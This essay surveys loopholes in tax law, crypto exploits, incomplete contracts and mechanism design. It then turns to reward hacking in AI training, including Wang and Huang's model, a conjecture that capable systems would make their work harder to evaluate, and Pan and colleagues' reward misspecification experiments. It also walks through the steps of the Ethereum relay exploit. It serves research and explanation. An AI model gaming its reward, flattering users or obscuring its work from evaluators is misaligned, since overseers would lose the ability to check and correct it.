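Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than that effect. A taxpayer whose transaction fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the transaction, even if a competent adviser approved the plan. But the test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and Congress left the courts to decide when that is.

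British judges were slower to look past the form of a transaction. Later in 1935 the House of Lords heard the case of the Duke of Westminster, who had promised his gardener and other staff annual payments by deed. He could deduct such payments from his taxable income, but not wages. The staff went on working, but most of the Lords held that the payments were annual payments rather than wages, so the Duke could deduct them. British courts began to disregard artificial tax schemes in 1981, and Parliament enacted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013.

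That rule covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", which lawyers call the double reasonableness test. HMRC has to show that nobody could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable, which is harder than persuading a judge that it was unreasonable. The judge considers, among other things, whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. HMRC must also consult an independent advisory panel before applying the rule. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme for rewarding employees in gold bullion.

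### The price of a vague rule

Lawyers call a precise provision a rule and a broad one a standard. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished them by when the law's content is decided. The legislature decides in advance what a rule allows, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, whereas a judge decides much of what a standard allows, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, after the driver has acted. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to work out answers for cases that may never arise, while a standard takes more work to use because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out the answer each time.

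Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* per case to apply, while a standard costs *S* and *s*. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper when *R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, or when *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). If the rule costs 300,000 euros more to write but saves 1,000 euros per case, the savings cover the extra cost after 300 cases. This favours rules for common conduct. For rare conduct, a legislature can use a standard or accept a crude rule, since the rule's errors will seldom matter.

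David Weisbach, in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), argued that accepting the errors of crude rules does not work in taxation. If a rule taxes a rare transaction too lightly, taxpayers will find the transaction and it will stop being rare. A legislature that relies on rules alone must then write another rule to close the gap, and another to close the gap in that one. Adding an anti-abuse standard lets the ordinary rules stay fairly simple, because taxpayers gain less by searching for unusual transactions that those rules tax too lightly.

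Weisbach's argument seems sound, and it applies to nearly all incentive schemes, because their agents can choose their conduct after reading the rules. But a standard makes the law less predictable. A firm has to act before it knows what a judge will think, and if the penalty is harsh, it may give up lawful transactions that merely look unusual. The outcome also depends on the judge. The Board of Tax Appeals and the Supreme Court read the same statute and disagreed about Gregory, and the Duke might well have lost in an American court. The double reasonableness test reduces both problems by reserving the anti-abuse rule for clear cases, but it also lets more of the doubtful schemes through.

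### Loopholes with a purpose on both sides

Leo Katz, a legal theorist, argues in *Why the Law Is So Perverse* (2011) that some loopholes follow from the structure of law, so better drafting and wiser judges could not remove them. He draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine several rankings into one. Laws usually serve several values, and combining even sensible values can produce a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

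Suppose a city repairs streets with deeper holes first, but also lets a street's residents give their turn to another street. Ash Street has the deepest hole, Birch Street the next deepest and Cedar Street the shallowest. Ash's residents give their turn to Cedar. Depth puts Ash before Birch and Birch before Cedar, but Cedar should come before Ash because Ash's residents agreed to it. No order satisfies all three. Cedar cannot get ahead of Birch on its own, but it can through a deal with Ash. A judge who looks to the policy's purpose finds two purposes, one favouring Birch and the other favouring the deal.

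Many people would accept three principles of income tax that conflict with one another: tax rates should rise with income, married couples with the same joint income should pay the same, and marriage should not change anyone's tax. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 50,000 euros and 30% above that. If marriage does not change anyone's tax, a couple with one earner on 100,000 pays 20,000, while a couple who earn 50,000 each pay 10,000 in total. If both couples instead pay 15,000 when married, the single-earner couple saves 5,000 by marrying and the other couple saves 5,000 by divorcing. The conflict arises whenever the tax rate rises between the two levels of income.

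The Boyters, an American couple, divorced abroad late in 1975 and remarried early in 1976, then did the same a year later, to avoid the higher tax on married couples. In 1981 an appeals court told the Tax Court to consider whether the divorces were shams. Judges can disregard a divorce that lasts a few weeks, but they can hardly treat a couple who never marry as married, even though that couple saves the same tax.

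Katz is right that such loopholes exist, but his theory explains fewer of them than his title suggests. Congress had no competing aim that required it to pay pulp mills for fuel they already burned, and no principle of electricity regulation entitled JP Morgan to its payments. Those schemes rested on mistaken assumptions that a designer could correct or a judge could disregard.

### Move and countermove

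The economist Edward Kane used the term "regulatory dialectic" for a cycle in which a regulator imposes a constraint, firms find a way around it, the regulator responds, and the firms adapt again. One of his main subjects was the limit that the United States introduced in the 1930s on the interest banks could pay depositors. When market rates rose far above the limit, banks competed with gifts and free services, and in the 1970s money-market funds, which the limit did not cover, offered savers higher returns. In 1980 Congress voted to phase the limit out.

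Kane stressed that firms adapt faster than regulators. A firm profits from adapting quickly, while a regulator has to gather evidence, consult and often win a vote. Each round of regulation therefore tends to include a period when people know about the loophole and can still use it.

An anti-abuse standard can shorten that period because it already covers the next scheme. But agents adapt to standards too. If courts require a purpose other than tax, an adviser can add a small chance of ordinary profit to the scheme. Congress anticipated this in a 2010 statute, which lets expected profit support a transaction only if it is substantial relative to the expected tax benefit. Otherwise, a taxpayer could defend a $1 million tax saving by pointing to a $1,000 profit.

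### Rules written wholly in software

In tax cases, a judge can look for a rule's purpose in the statute and its history. For some financial platforms, the code is almost the only evidence of purpose. These platforms run on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically, and some of their users maintain that "code is law", meaning that whatever the program permits is allowed.

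In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from one such platform, Mango Markets, and used this argument to defend it. Users could borrow against their assets, and the software used market prices as a proxy for the value of that collateral. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the platform's token, and then borrowed against contracts tied to that price.

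A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025 because prosecutors had not sufficiently connected the trading to New York, where they brought the case, and had not proved the false statement that wire fraud requires (Venable, *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, 2025). The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud but only vacated the other two convictions, which left prosecutors free to retry those charges (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025).

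On wire fraud, the judge found no evidence that pressing a button labelled "borrow" committed a user to repay. Mango had no terms of service, and the button could equally have read "access collateral". Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the platform measured its value itself. But the ruling does not make code a complete defence. Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) notes that the judge assessed the lawfulness of trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, and did not consider Mango's code relevant to it.

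Prosecutors set out their appeal in December 2025, arguing that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a minimum level of collateral until they repaid. They add that people controlled the software and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. In November 2026, another judge still relied on Eisenberg's acquittal to acquit two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno.

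Their case concerned Ethereum, a blockchain on which transactions wait in public view before a computer called a validator adds them to the record in a block. Trading bots watch for a large purchase, buy just ahead of it, and sell just after it has raised the price. This is a sandwich attack. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describes how the brothers turned it against the bots in April 2023:

1. They posted eight purchases as bait, timed for when their own validator was due to propose the next block. The bots prepared their trades around the bait.
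2. An intermediary called a relay held the block's contents. It was supposed to reveal them only after the validator had signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged. The brothers signed with faulty data, which the relay failed to check properly, and it revealed the contents.
3. The Ethereum network rejected the block because of the faulty signature, which gave the brothers time to substitute their own. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales.
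4. The bots bought as planned and pushed up the price, and the brothers sold to them. The bots' owners lost about $25 million and held almost worthless tokens.

The brothers' first trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. She found that the bait contained no promise to the bots. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that prosecutors also failed to show that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block. The signature might equally have been a commitment either to propose the block or to pay the penalty that Ethereum's software imposes, which the brothers' validator incurred.

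According to Protos' *Code is Law*, Clarke accepted that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of the software's design but held that this was not fraud. She did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or had broken laws that prosecutors had not charged them under.

These rulings do not go as far as the slogan "code is law". Eisenberg and the brothers faced prison, while Gregory faced a tax bill, and judges are rightly reluctant to stretch a criminal statute beyond its wording. The wire-fraud statute punishes deception, not every kind of abuse. A ban on manipulation might cover more conduct, but Subramanian's decision on venue did not settle whether Eisenberg had broken one.

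A rule's purpose is harder to identify on Ethereum than in tax law. Congress enacted the reorganization provision, so a court could ask what Congress was trying to do. Ethereum has no legislature and, in Clarke's description, no terms of use. The bots' owners expected the relay to keep their trades private, but Clarke held that traders' expectations about a system are not promises by the people who use it. The owners were also trying to profit at other traders' expense, so it isn't obvious whose purpose a court should have enforced.

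### Contracts and AI objectives

Most contracts specify far less than a tax statute does, yet they work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield asked why in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, writing down even the foreseeable ones costs too much, and a court may be unable to verify some of what matters. An AI training objective is incomplete for similar reasons.

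Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and someone later leaves a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase, even though the contract does not mention vases. The worker knows that people object to broken vases, that the employer could dismiss or sue someone careless, and that a court would read a duty of reasonable care into the contract. A robot rewarded only for boxes has no such duty in its objective. If the direct route is faster, training favours knocking over the vase.

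Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers cannot solve the problem just by writing better objectives. AI systems also need a way to supply the missing terms as people do, by predicting what a community would approve of or punish. This diagnosis is persuasive, but part of it is dated because, as *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes, it predates the current way of building AI agents. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about vases, contracts and manners, and a modern one could probably describe what the employer would want. That ability does not guarantee that it will act accordingly. If developers still reward only moving boxes, training can favour breaking the vase even when the model could explain why it shouldn't.

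Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform, starting with $100,000. A human employee would assume that the instruction excludes fraud, and would probably ask before staking the whole sum on one product. The user of an AI agent must either hope that it makes similar assumptions or write them down and risk leaving one out.

### When judgment comes after the harm

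More than six years passed between Gregory's sale and the Supreme Court's decision, but the delay did little damage because the government could still collect the tax. The brothers took their $25 million in about 12 seconds and were acquitted three and a half years later. If Clarke had ruled against them, a court could still have ordered them to give up money, but a court order could not make stolen medical records private again or restore research data that had no backup.

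The prospect of a court judgment may deter people from causing a loss, even one the court can't repair. According to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), this deterrence fails when the person responsible cannot pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit. Suppose a company with 1 million euros can earn 100,000 by running an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing 50 million euros of damage. The expected damage is 500,000 euros, five times the gain. The company runs the agent anyway because it can lose no more than it owns, which limits its expected liability to 10,000 euros.

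AI agents are harder to deter because a lawsuit doesn't threaten software as it does a person. It can deter only the people who build or deploy the agent, and this works only if they can predict and control what the agent does. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at superhuman speed and scale. That argument is theoretical, but each step is plausible. For example, an agent could complete thousands of transactions before anyone reads the first, while an employer might notice and dismiss a dishonest clerk after ten.

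In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about courts, which they say answer questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact. They propose registering each agent to a legally responsible person and checking its legal authority whenever it acts. Their claim that existing law cannot manage the risk deserves some caution, since they are arguing for their own system. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, four months before the filing. A judgment could take years. If it went against OpenAI, it might well change how developers test later models, but it would come too late to prevent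 the July attack.

Shavell's remedy is to regulate conduct before any harm occurs when those responsible can't pay or are unlikely to be sued. A regulator might require a licence, a test or a safeguard before a company may run an agent. But the regulator must again decide in advance what to require, without knowing every way an agent could meet the requirement and still do the harm.

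## Why can a scheme that is optimal on paper fail when its model is slightly wrong?

A regulator who sets requirements before any harm occurs has to work from a model, and so does anyone who uses mechanism design to calculate the best scheme. A slightly wrong model can often lead to a much worse outcome, because a tiny error can change which action the agent chooses.

If a road contractor spends 20 euros to fill a pothole, a city that wants to spend as little as possible would calculate that it should pay 20 euros, or a cent more to give the contractor a reason to do the work. If the asphalt for each hole then costs 10 cents more, the contractor stops working. A price of 25 euros is wasteful by this calculation, but it leaves a 5-euro margin for error.

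The loss from a modeling error depends on what the designer got wrong, and improving the model reduces only some of these losses. For example, an employer may leave a task out of the performance measure, a seller may misjudge what buyers want, or the parties to a contract may be less sure of the facts than its author assumed.

### Work that nobody measures

Many employers pay fixed wages even though they could measure some of what their workers produce. Economists used to explain this mainly by risk, since pay that depends on results also depends on luck. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation that works even when the measure is good and workers respond strongly to it. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and if the employer pays for only one of them, workers lose money for every hour they spend on the others. One of the paper's examples is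 a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

Suppose a mechanic has ten hours to divide between repairing machines and training apprentices. The workshop's owner values the two equally but can count only repairs. Output in each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. An even split produces √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If the owner pays only for repairs and the mechanic cares only about pay, all ten hours go into repairs and output is √10 ≈ 3.16, a loss of 29%.

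The workshop might do better with a flat wage. Suppose the mechanic would then work fewer hours, *h*, but would split them evenly, having no reason to favour repairs. Output would be 2√(*h*/2), or √(2*h*), which is more than the 3.16 from paying for repairs whenever *h* is more than five. The flat wage is therefore better as long as the mechanic would still work more than half the original hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a fair amount of work for a flat wage, which is true of many jobs but not all.

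Their argument is strongest when tasks compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), a paper on combining the outputs of AI models, describes how economists distinguish substitutes from complements. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that effort easier. If apprentices learn by helping with repairs, the mechanic's two tasks are complements, and paying for repairs may well produce more training too.

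The loss is also smaller when the missing task matters less. If the workshop valued training only a tenth as much as repairs, the best possible result would be worth 3.18, and a mechanic who ignored training would still produce 3.16, a loss of only 0.02.

That reassurance holds only if the worst a mechanic can do to a task is neglect it. Training can't fall below zero, which is why the loss in the first example stops at 29%. But suppose the mechanic can strip parts from working machines to fix broken ones, and each unit of damage adds 0.1 to the repair count. The mechanic gains from every unit, while the workshop loses a net 0.9. After ten units, total output is 3.16 + 1 − 10 = −5.84, and the pay scheme gives the mechanic no reason to stop there. The loss has no limit unless something outside the scheme, such as the number of machines in the building, sets one.

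### The same model applied to AI

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on the risks of misaligned objectives, describes the problem of specifying an AI system's reward as closely related to this part of economics. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model directly to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their preprint, a developer values *N* qualities of a system's work, such as accuracy and brevity, but evaluates only *K* of them. They prove that if the system has limited resources and training makes it respond to the evaluation, it will put too little effort into the qualities left out, whichever training method the developer uses.

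In their model, a number λ between 0 and 1 describes how strongly the reward, rather than the developer's actual goals, drives the system's behaviour. The system gives a measured quality a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is the quality's weight in the reward and *w* is its true value. An unmeasured quality gets only (1 − λ)*w*. If *r* and *w* are both 1 in the workshop, a mechanic with λ = 0.5 gives repairs a weight of 1 and training a weight of 0.5, and spends eight hours on repairs and two on training. The loss is 5% rather than 29%. With λ = 0.9 it is 23%. A little concern for the neglected task reduces the loss considerably because the first hours spent on it are the most productive.

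Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which qualities a system will overdo: the system's weight on a quality divided by that quality's true value. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, the reward overvalues user satisfaction and the index predicts flattery. The index seems useful for ranking risks, but they also claim that a system will put too much effort into any measured quality that the reward overvalues, which is not always true. With three equally valued qualities, square-root output, λ = 0.5 and reward weights of 2, 10 and 0, the reward overvalues the first quality, but that quality gets only about 7% of the effort instead of the third it should get, because the second draws so much away.

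Wang and Huang intend their axioms to be ones no alignment researcher could deny, but at least two are questionable. One is that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it evaluates. They count a single overall score as one dimension and argue that it leaves almost everything else uncontrolled. But one score is enough if it adds up the right things. If customers' ratings rose by exactly the value of the repairs and the training, a mechanic paid by rating would split the hours evenly. Distortion arises when a score omits something or gives it the wrong weight. Real scores presumably always do this to some degree, so the conclusion is probably still right, but the evidence for it is experience with scores, not the number of dimensions.

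The other doubtful axiom concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of all pairs interact. If every pair does, ten tools give 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and a hundred tools give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. A developer who evaluates five qualities per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050, or about 10%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

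This is a problem for developers if the fixed share is realistic. But some tools, such as a calendar and an image editor, may have little to do with each other. If each tool interacts with only five others, the number of interacting pairs grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a developer can keep up by spending a constant amount per tool. Wang and Huang rule out a share of zero, arguing that combining tools would then be pointless, but combining each tool with five others would still be useful.

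Lower coverage also does not always mean greater loss. Their claim that hacking keeps getting more severe as tools multiply assumes that it does, which they have not proved. Suppose a system has many equally valued qualities, each with square-root output, and *r* and *w* are again 1. The table shows how much of the best possible value the developer loses.

| Share of qualities evaluated | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if the system cares only about reward |
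|---|---|---|
| One half | 5.1% | 29% |
| One tenth | 3.5% | 68% |
| One hundredth | 0.5% | 90% |

With λ = 0.5, the loss shrinks because so little measured work is left to draw effort away from the rest. The effect of extra tools therefore depends heavily on how far the system has adopted the developer's goals, which the formal model takes as given. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same AI model more tools and checking whether the unevaluated qualities get worse, but they report no such test.

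They also conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system would neglect what the evaluation misses and also start making its work harder to evaluate. They say they have only part of a proof, and that it needs an assumption stronger than their axioms.

### Prices with nothing to spare

A designer can measure everything relevant and still lose a lot by misjudging what people want. Suppose a seller offers premium and basic versions of a product, neither of which costs anything to produce. Half the buyers value premium at 10 euros and basic at 6, while the rest value either version at 4. The seller can't tell the buyers apart, so it has to set prices that lead each group to choose the version meant for it.

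Basic can't cost more than 4 euros, or the second group won't buy it. At that price the first group would gain 6 − 4 = 2 euros from buying basic, so they must gain at least 2 euros from premium too, which means it can't cost more than 8. At 8 euros they are indifferent between the two, and economists usually assume that indifferent buyers choose what the seller prefers. Half the buyers then pay 8 euros and half pay 4, so the average is 6.

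Now suppose the first group really values premium at 9.99 euros. Buying premium would leave these buyers 1.99 euros better off, while basic still leaves them 2 euros better off, so they all switch to basic and the average falls to 4 euros. An error of one cent has cost the seller a third of the revenue, because each buyer who switches to gain a cent pays the seller 4 euros less. A more accurate model doesn't help unless it is exactly right, since buyers who value premium at 9.9999 euros would switch too.

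*Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) shows that the problem is general. A profit-maximizing seller raises each price until some buyer in the model is just willing to pay it, or just prefers that item to another. If the seller has misjudged preferences even slightly, the buyer may choose the other item instead. When that item is much less profitable, the loss can be large, and it need not vanish as the error shrinks.

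In their repair, the seller first works out the best menu as if the model were correct, then gives buyers back a fixed fraction of the profit on each item. Production costs nothing here, so the profit on an item is its price. Giving back 5% cuts the price of premium to 7.60 euros and basic to 3.80. The first group now gains 9.99 − 7.60 = 2.39 euros from premium and 6 − 3.80 = 2.20 from basic, so they choose premium again. The seller earns an average of 5.70 euros per buyer.

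The discount works because it is larger, in euros, on items that earn more. It also limits how much the seller can lose. Let *e* be the largest possible error in any of the model's valuations, and *s* the fraction of profit the seller gives back. Suppose a buyer in the model would choose an item with full price *p*, but the corresponding real buyer, seeing the discounted prices, chooses another item with full price *p′*.

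1. The buyer in the model prefers the first item at full prices, and so values it at least *p* − *p′* more than the second.
2. The real buyer prefers the second item at discounted prices, and so values the first at most (1 − *s*)(*p* − *p′*) more than the second.
3. Each valuation can be wrong by *e*, so the two buyers' differences in value can be at most 2*e* apart. Therefore (*p* − *p′*) − (1 − *s*)(*p* − *p′*) ≤ 2*e*, which simplifies to *s*(*p* − *p′*) ≤ 2*e*.
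4. The switch therefore costs the seller at most 2*e*/*s*. The discount costs at most *sp* more, so the total loss compared with *p* is at most *sp* + 2*e*/*s*.

Giving back a larger fraction raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at *s* = √(2*e*/*p*). With a price of 8 euros and an error of at most one cent, *s* is 5%, and the seller loses at most 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 euros on a buyer who would have paid 8. In the example, the seller loses only 0.40 euros on that buyer, because the buyer doesn't switch.

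A shopkeeper would be unlikely to give away 5% to fix this example, because cutting the price of premium alone by two cents, to 7.98 euros, leaves the first group 2.01 euros and brings the average back up to 5.99. But in a longer menu, a small cut like this can lose the seller money. Suppose the seller adds a luxury version, and half of the first group value luxury at 16 euros, premium at 12 and basic at 8. The other buyers get nothing extra from luxury. The seller charges 12 for luxury, which leaves its buyers 4 euros, exactly what they would get from premium at 8 or basic at 4. If the seller now takes two cents off premium, they all switch from luxury to premium and pay 7.98 instead of 12.

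To prevent this, the seller has to discount luxury by more than premium, and any item more profitable than luxury by even more. This is easy with three items, but with hundreds of items and uncertain valuations, the seller may not know which items buyers are close to switching between. If the seller gives back a fixed fraction of the profit on each item, more profitable items get larger discounts, so the seller doesn't need to know this. At 5% off, luxury buyers gain 4.60 euros from luxury, and would gain 4.40 from premium or 4.20 from basic.

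An earlier version of the work, Madarász and Prat (2010), *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, proves that cuts of the wrong kind can fail however good the model becomes. The proof uses a market like the following one for shoes, whose numbers are invented. Everyone values a plain pair at 4 euros. Half the buyers value no other pair more highly, while each of the others has an ideal fit and would value a pair made to it at between 4 and 8 euros. Buyers with similar fits have nearly the same valuations. A seller who knew every fit could sell each of these buyers a fitted pair at full value, for an average of 5 euros per buyer across the whole market.

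The seller's model instead contains a limited number of evenly spaced fits, each priced at its full value to the buyer it suits exactly. Nearly every real buyer falls between two of these fits. A slightly wrong fit lowers the value of the shoes by more than the buyer can save by choosing a cheaper fit nearby, so no fitted pair is worth its price to them, and almost everyone buys a plain pair. The seller earns 4 euros on average whether the model contains ten fits or ten million. Giving buyers back a share of the profit on each pair helps, because fitted pairs earn more and so get larger discounts. A smaller share is enough when the gaps between fits are narrower. Taking the same amount off every price doesn't help, because it makes plain shoes cheaper too.

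Madarász and Prat also compare their repaired menu with the best one the seller could have designed with perfect knowledge. This doubles the bound, because the proof must account for the model's error twice, once in moving from the true preferences to the model and once in moving back. The guarantee is weak unless the model is very accurate. If valuations can be wrong by 1% of the largest possible profit on a sale, the seller should give back about 14%, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 57% of that largest profit. With errors of at most 0.01%, these figures fall to 1.4% and 5.7%. They are worst cases for a very broad class of markets, and a seller who knows more about the market could probably do better.

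The seller must also know a ceiling on the error. Madarász and Prat allow for some doubt about it by including the chance that the ceiling is wrong and assuming zero profit if it is. They also assume that every buyer of a given item costs the same to serve, which excludes insurance, where a sick customer costs more than a healthy one. The failure they describe occurs only if buyers are tempted by an alternative that earns the seller much less. If buyers differ in only one respect and are tempted only by items that earn almost the same, small errors cause small losses even without the repair. When buyers differ in several respects, however, Madarász and Prat consider it normal for them to be tempted by items with larger differences in profit.

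Buyers in this model can only choose from the menu or walk away. The contractor's drill was not a listed option, and guarantees against unlisted actions require different methods.

### Doubts about what the other side knows

Basel II relied on banks to report their own risk, and reporting less risk let them hold less capital. Mechanism design has a remedy for false reports if someone else also knows the truth. The designer lets that person challenge a report, and sets payments so that anyone who lies or challenges an honest report loses money. The economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo published a general method for this in 1988. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows that the method can fail if the parties have even the slightest doubt about the facts.

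Their example, which comes from Oliver Hart and Moore, has a buyer and a seller who both know the quality of a good. The good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. They would like to agree in advance that the buyer will pay exactly what the good is worth. But a court can't verify quality, so a contract that simply says "14 if high, 10 if low" is unenforceable. The Moore-Repullo mechanism gets round the court in three steps:

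1. The buyer announces the quality. If the buyer says "high", the price is 14 and the matter ends there.
2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can accept this, in which case the price is 10, or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then have the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays the third party 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

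Suppose the quality is high but the buyer says "low". After a challenge, the buyer would rather take the good for 6, which leaves 14 − 6 = 8, than toss a coin for it, which is worth 7 on average. The seller then receives 15 instead of 10, and so gains by challenging. The buyer ends up with 14 − 6 − 9 = −1, which is worse than the 14 − 14 = 0 from telling the truth.

If the quality really is low, a challenged buyer would gain only 10 − 6 = 4 by accepting the good, compared with 5 from the coin toss, and would therefore refuse. The seller would then average −4, from a 50% chance of keeping a good worth 10 minus a fine of 9. Since accepting the announcement gives the seller 10, the seller does not challenge an honest buyer. If both parties are certain of the quality, and each knows that the other is certain, truth-telling is the only reasonable outcome.

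Aghion and colleagues keep the payments the same but introduce a small amount of doubt about the quality. Each party now sees a signal of it that is almost always right, but the buyer's is much more reliable. For instance, the seller's might be wrong about one time in 100 and the buyer's one time in 10,000.

If both parties expect the buyer to be honest, a seller who has seen a high signal and hears the buyer say "low" will conclude that the seller's own signal is probably the wrong one. If high and low quality were equally likely to begin with, the odds are about 200 to 1 that the quality is low. Challenging an honest buyer is expensive, so the seller accepts the announcement. But the buyer can work this out too, and so gains by saying "low" after seeing a high signal, paying 10 for a good worth 14 and expecting no challenge.

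The problem remains even when signals are very accurate. If the seller is wrong one time in a million and the buyer one time in a trillion, a seller who hears an unexpected "low" has even more reason to trust the buyer. Aghion and colleagues prove that, even if the parties can lie or challenge at random, no series of equilibria comes arbitrarily close to honest reporting backed by reliable challenges as the doubts in this example shrink to zero. The mechanism's success when both parties are certain is therefore little evidence that it will work when they are almost certain.

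They also find a worse outcome under a different pattern of errors, in which a low signal is usually the correct one when the two disagree. The buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. A challenge would lose the seller money, because the buyer would take it as a sign that the seller had seen a low signal, conclude that the quality was low, and refuse the good at 6. A buyer who was certain that the good was worth 14 would never refuse it at that price, so the seller could ignore any threat to do so, but a small doubt makes the threat believable. This outcome is less convincing as a prediction of what real buyers would do, because it depends on how a buyer interprets a challenge that neither side expected. It is still an equilibrium, though, so the mechanism fails to meet the designer's goal of having no bad ones.

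A cleverer sequence of fines and offers would not remove the difficulty. Aghion and colleagues prove that it affects every mechanism of this general kind if the number of situations and moves is finite and the designer's goal lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity. A goal has this property if it keeps selecting the same outcome when circumstances change, as long as that outcome hasn't dropped in anyone's ranking. The buyer and seller's goal lacks it. They want the good to sell for 10 when its quality is low and 14 when its quality is high, even though high quality makes a sale at 10 more attractive to the buyer and no less attractive to the seller. A fixed price of 10 would have the property, but the price would then no longer depend on quality. According to Aghion and colleagues, most goals in contract theory lack the property too.

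The proof shows only that some arbitrarily small doubts allow a bad equilibrium. Other doubts may not, and people may not end up in the bad equilibrium even when it exists. The failure of honest reporting also depends on the buyer being much better informed than the seller. This is fairly common in practice, but the argument would not apply directly if the designer knew that the seller was better informed. The possible loss in this example is limited to 4 per sale, because the seller gets 10 for a good worth 14, though it does not shrink as the parties become more certain.

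They suggest a remedy that relies less on exact reporting. They show that if only the buyer knows what the good is worth, it can help to give the seller another option, such as using the good or selling it elsewhere. An asset's owner usually has that option, and can refuse a poor price without proving the asset's quality to anyone.

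## Do more capable agents exploit more loopholes?

The California generators that didn't bid as JP Morgan did may have been unable to find the loopholes it used, or unwilling to use them. They may also have had less reason to look, since a trader whose desk profits from each loophole found will search harder than a plant engineer on a fixed salary.

The claim that more capable AI systems will exploit more loopholes conflates three things: the ability to find a loophole, the willingness to use it, and training that rewards using it. There is fairly good evidence that more capable systems are better at finding loopholes. Their willingness to use them has increased in some cases and decreased in others, and seems to depend mostly on how developers train them.

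### Agents that know only the score

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran one of the first systematic tests. They wrote nine flawed scoring rules for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents to maximize each score and measured how well the agents did on the real goal. They varied capability mainly through the size of the agent's neural network, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

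In one traffic simulation, the real goal included short commutes, but the score rewarded high average speed. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Agents with small networks let these cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway, and all ten average 20 metres per second if a tenth merges. If the tenth stays stopped on the slip road, the other nine might average 25, which raises the average over all ten to 22.5 even though the tenth car never finishes its commute.

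Performance on the real goal fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable. In four of those, it fell abruptly at a certain level of capability, so an engineer who had tested only weaker agents would have had little warning.

In the other four cases, greater capability did no such harm. In Riverraid, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the real goal was to score points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points. Some agents found a bug that let the plane sit safely at the start of the level, but points generally rose along with the flawed reward.

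These experiments hardly test whether agents are willing to exploit a loophole they can recognize as unintended. The agents were trained only to maximize the score and had no information about commuting. A language model, by contrast, could probably explain why stopping the car is a bad solution.

### Finding tax loopholes on request

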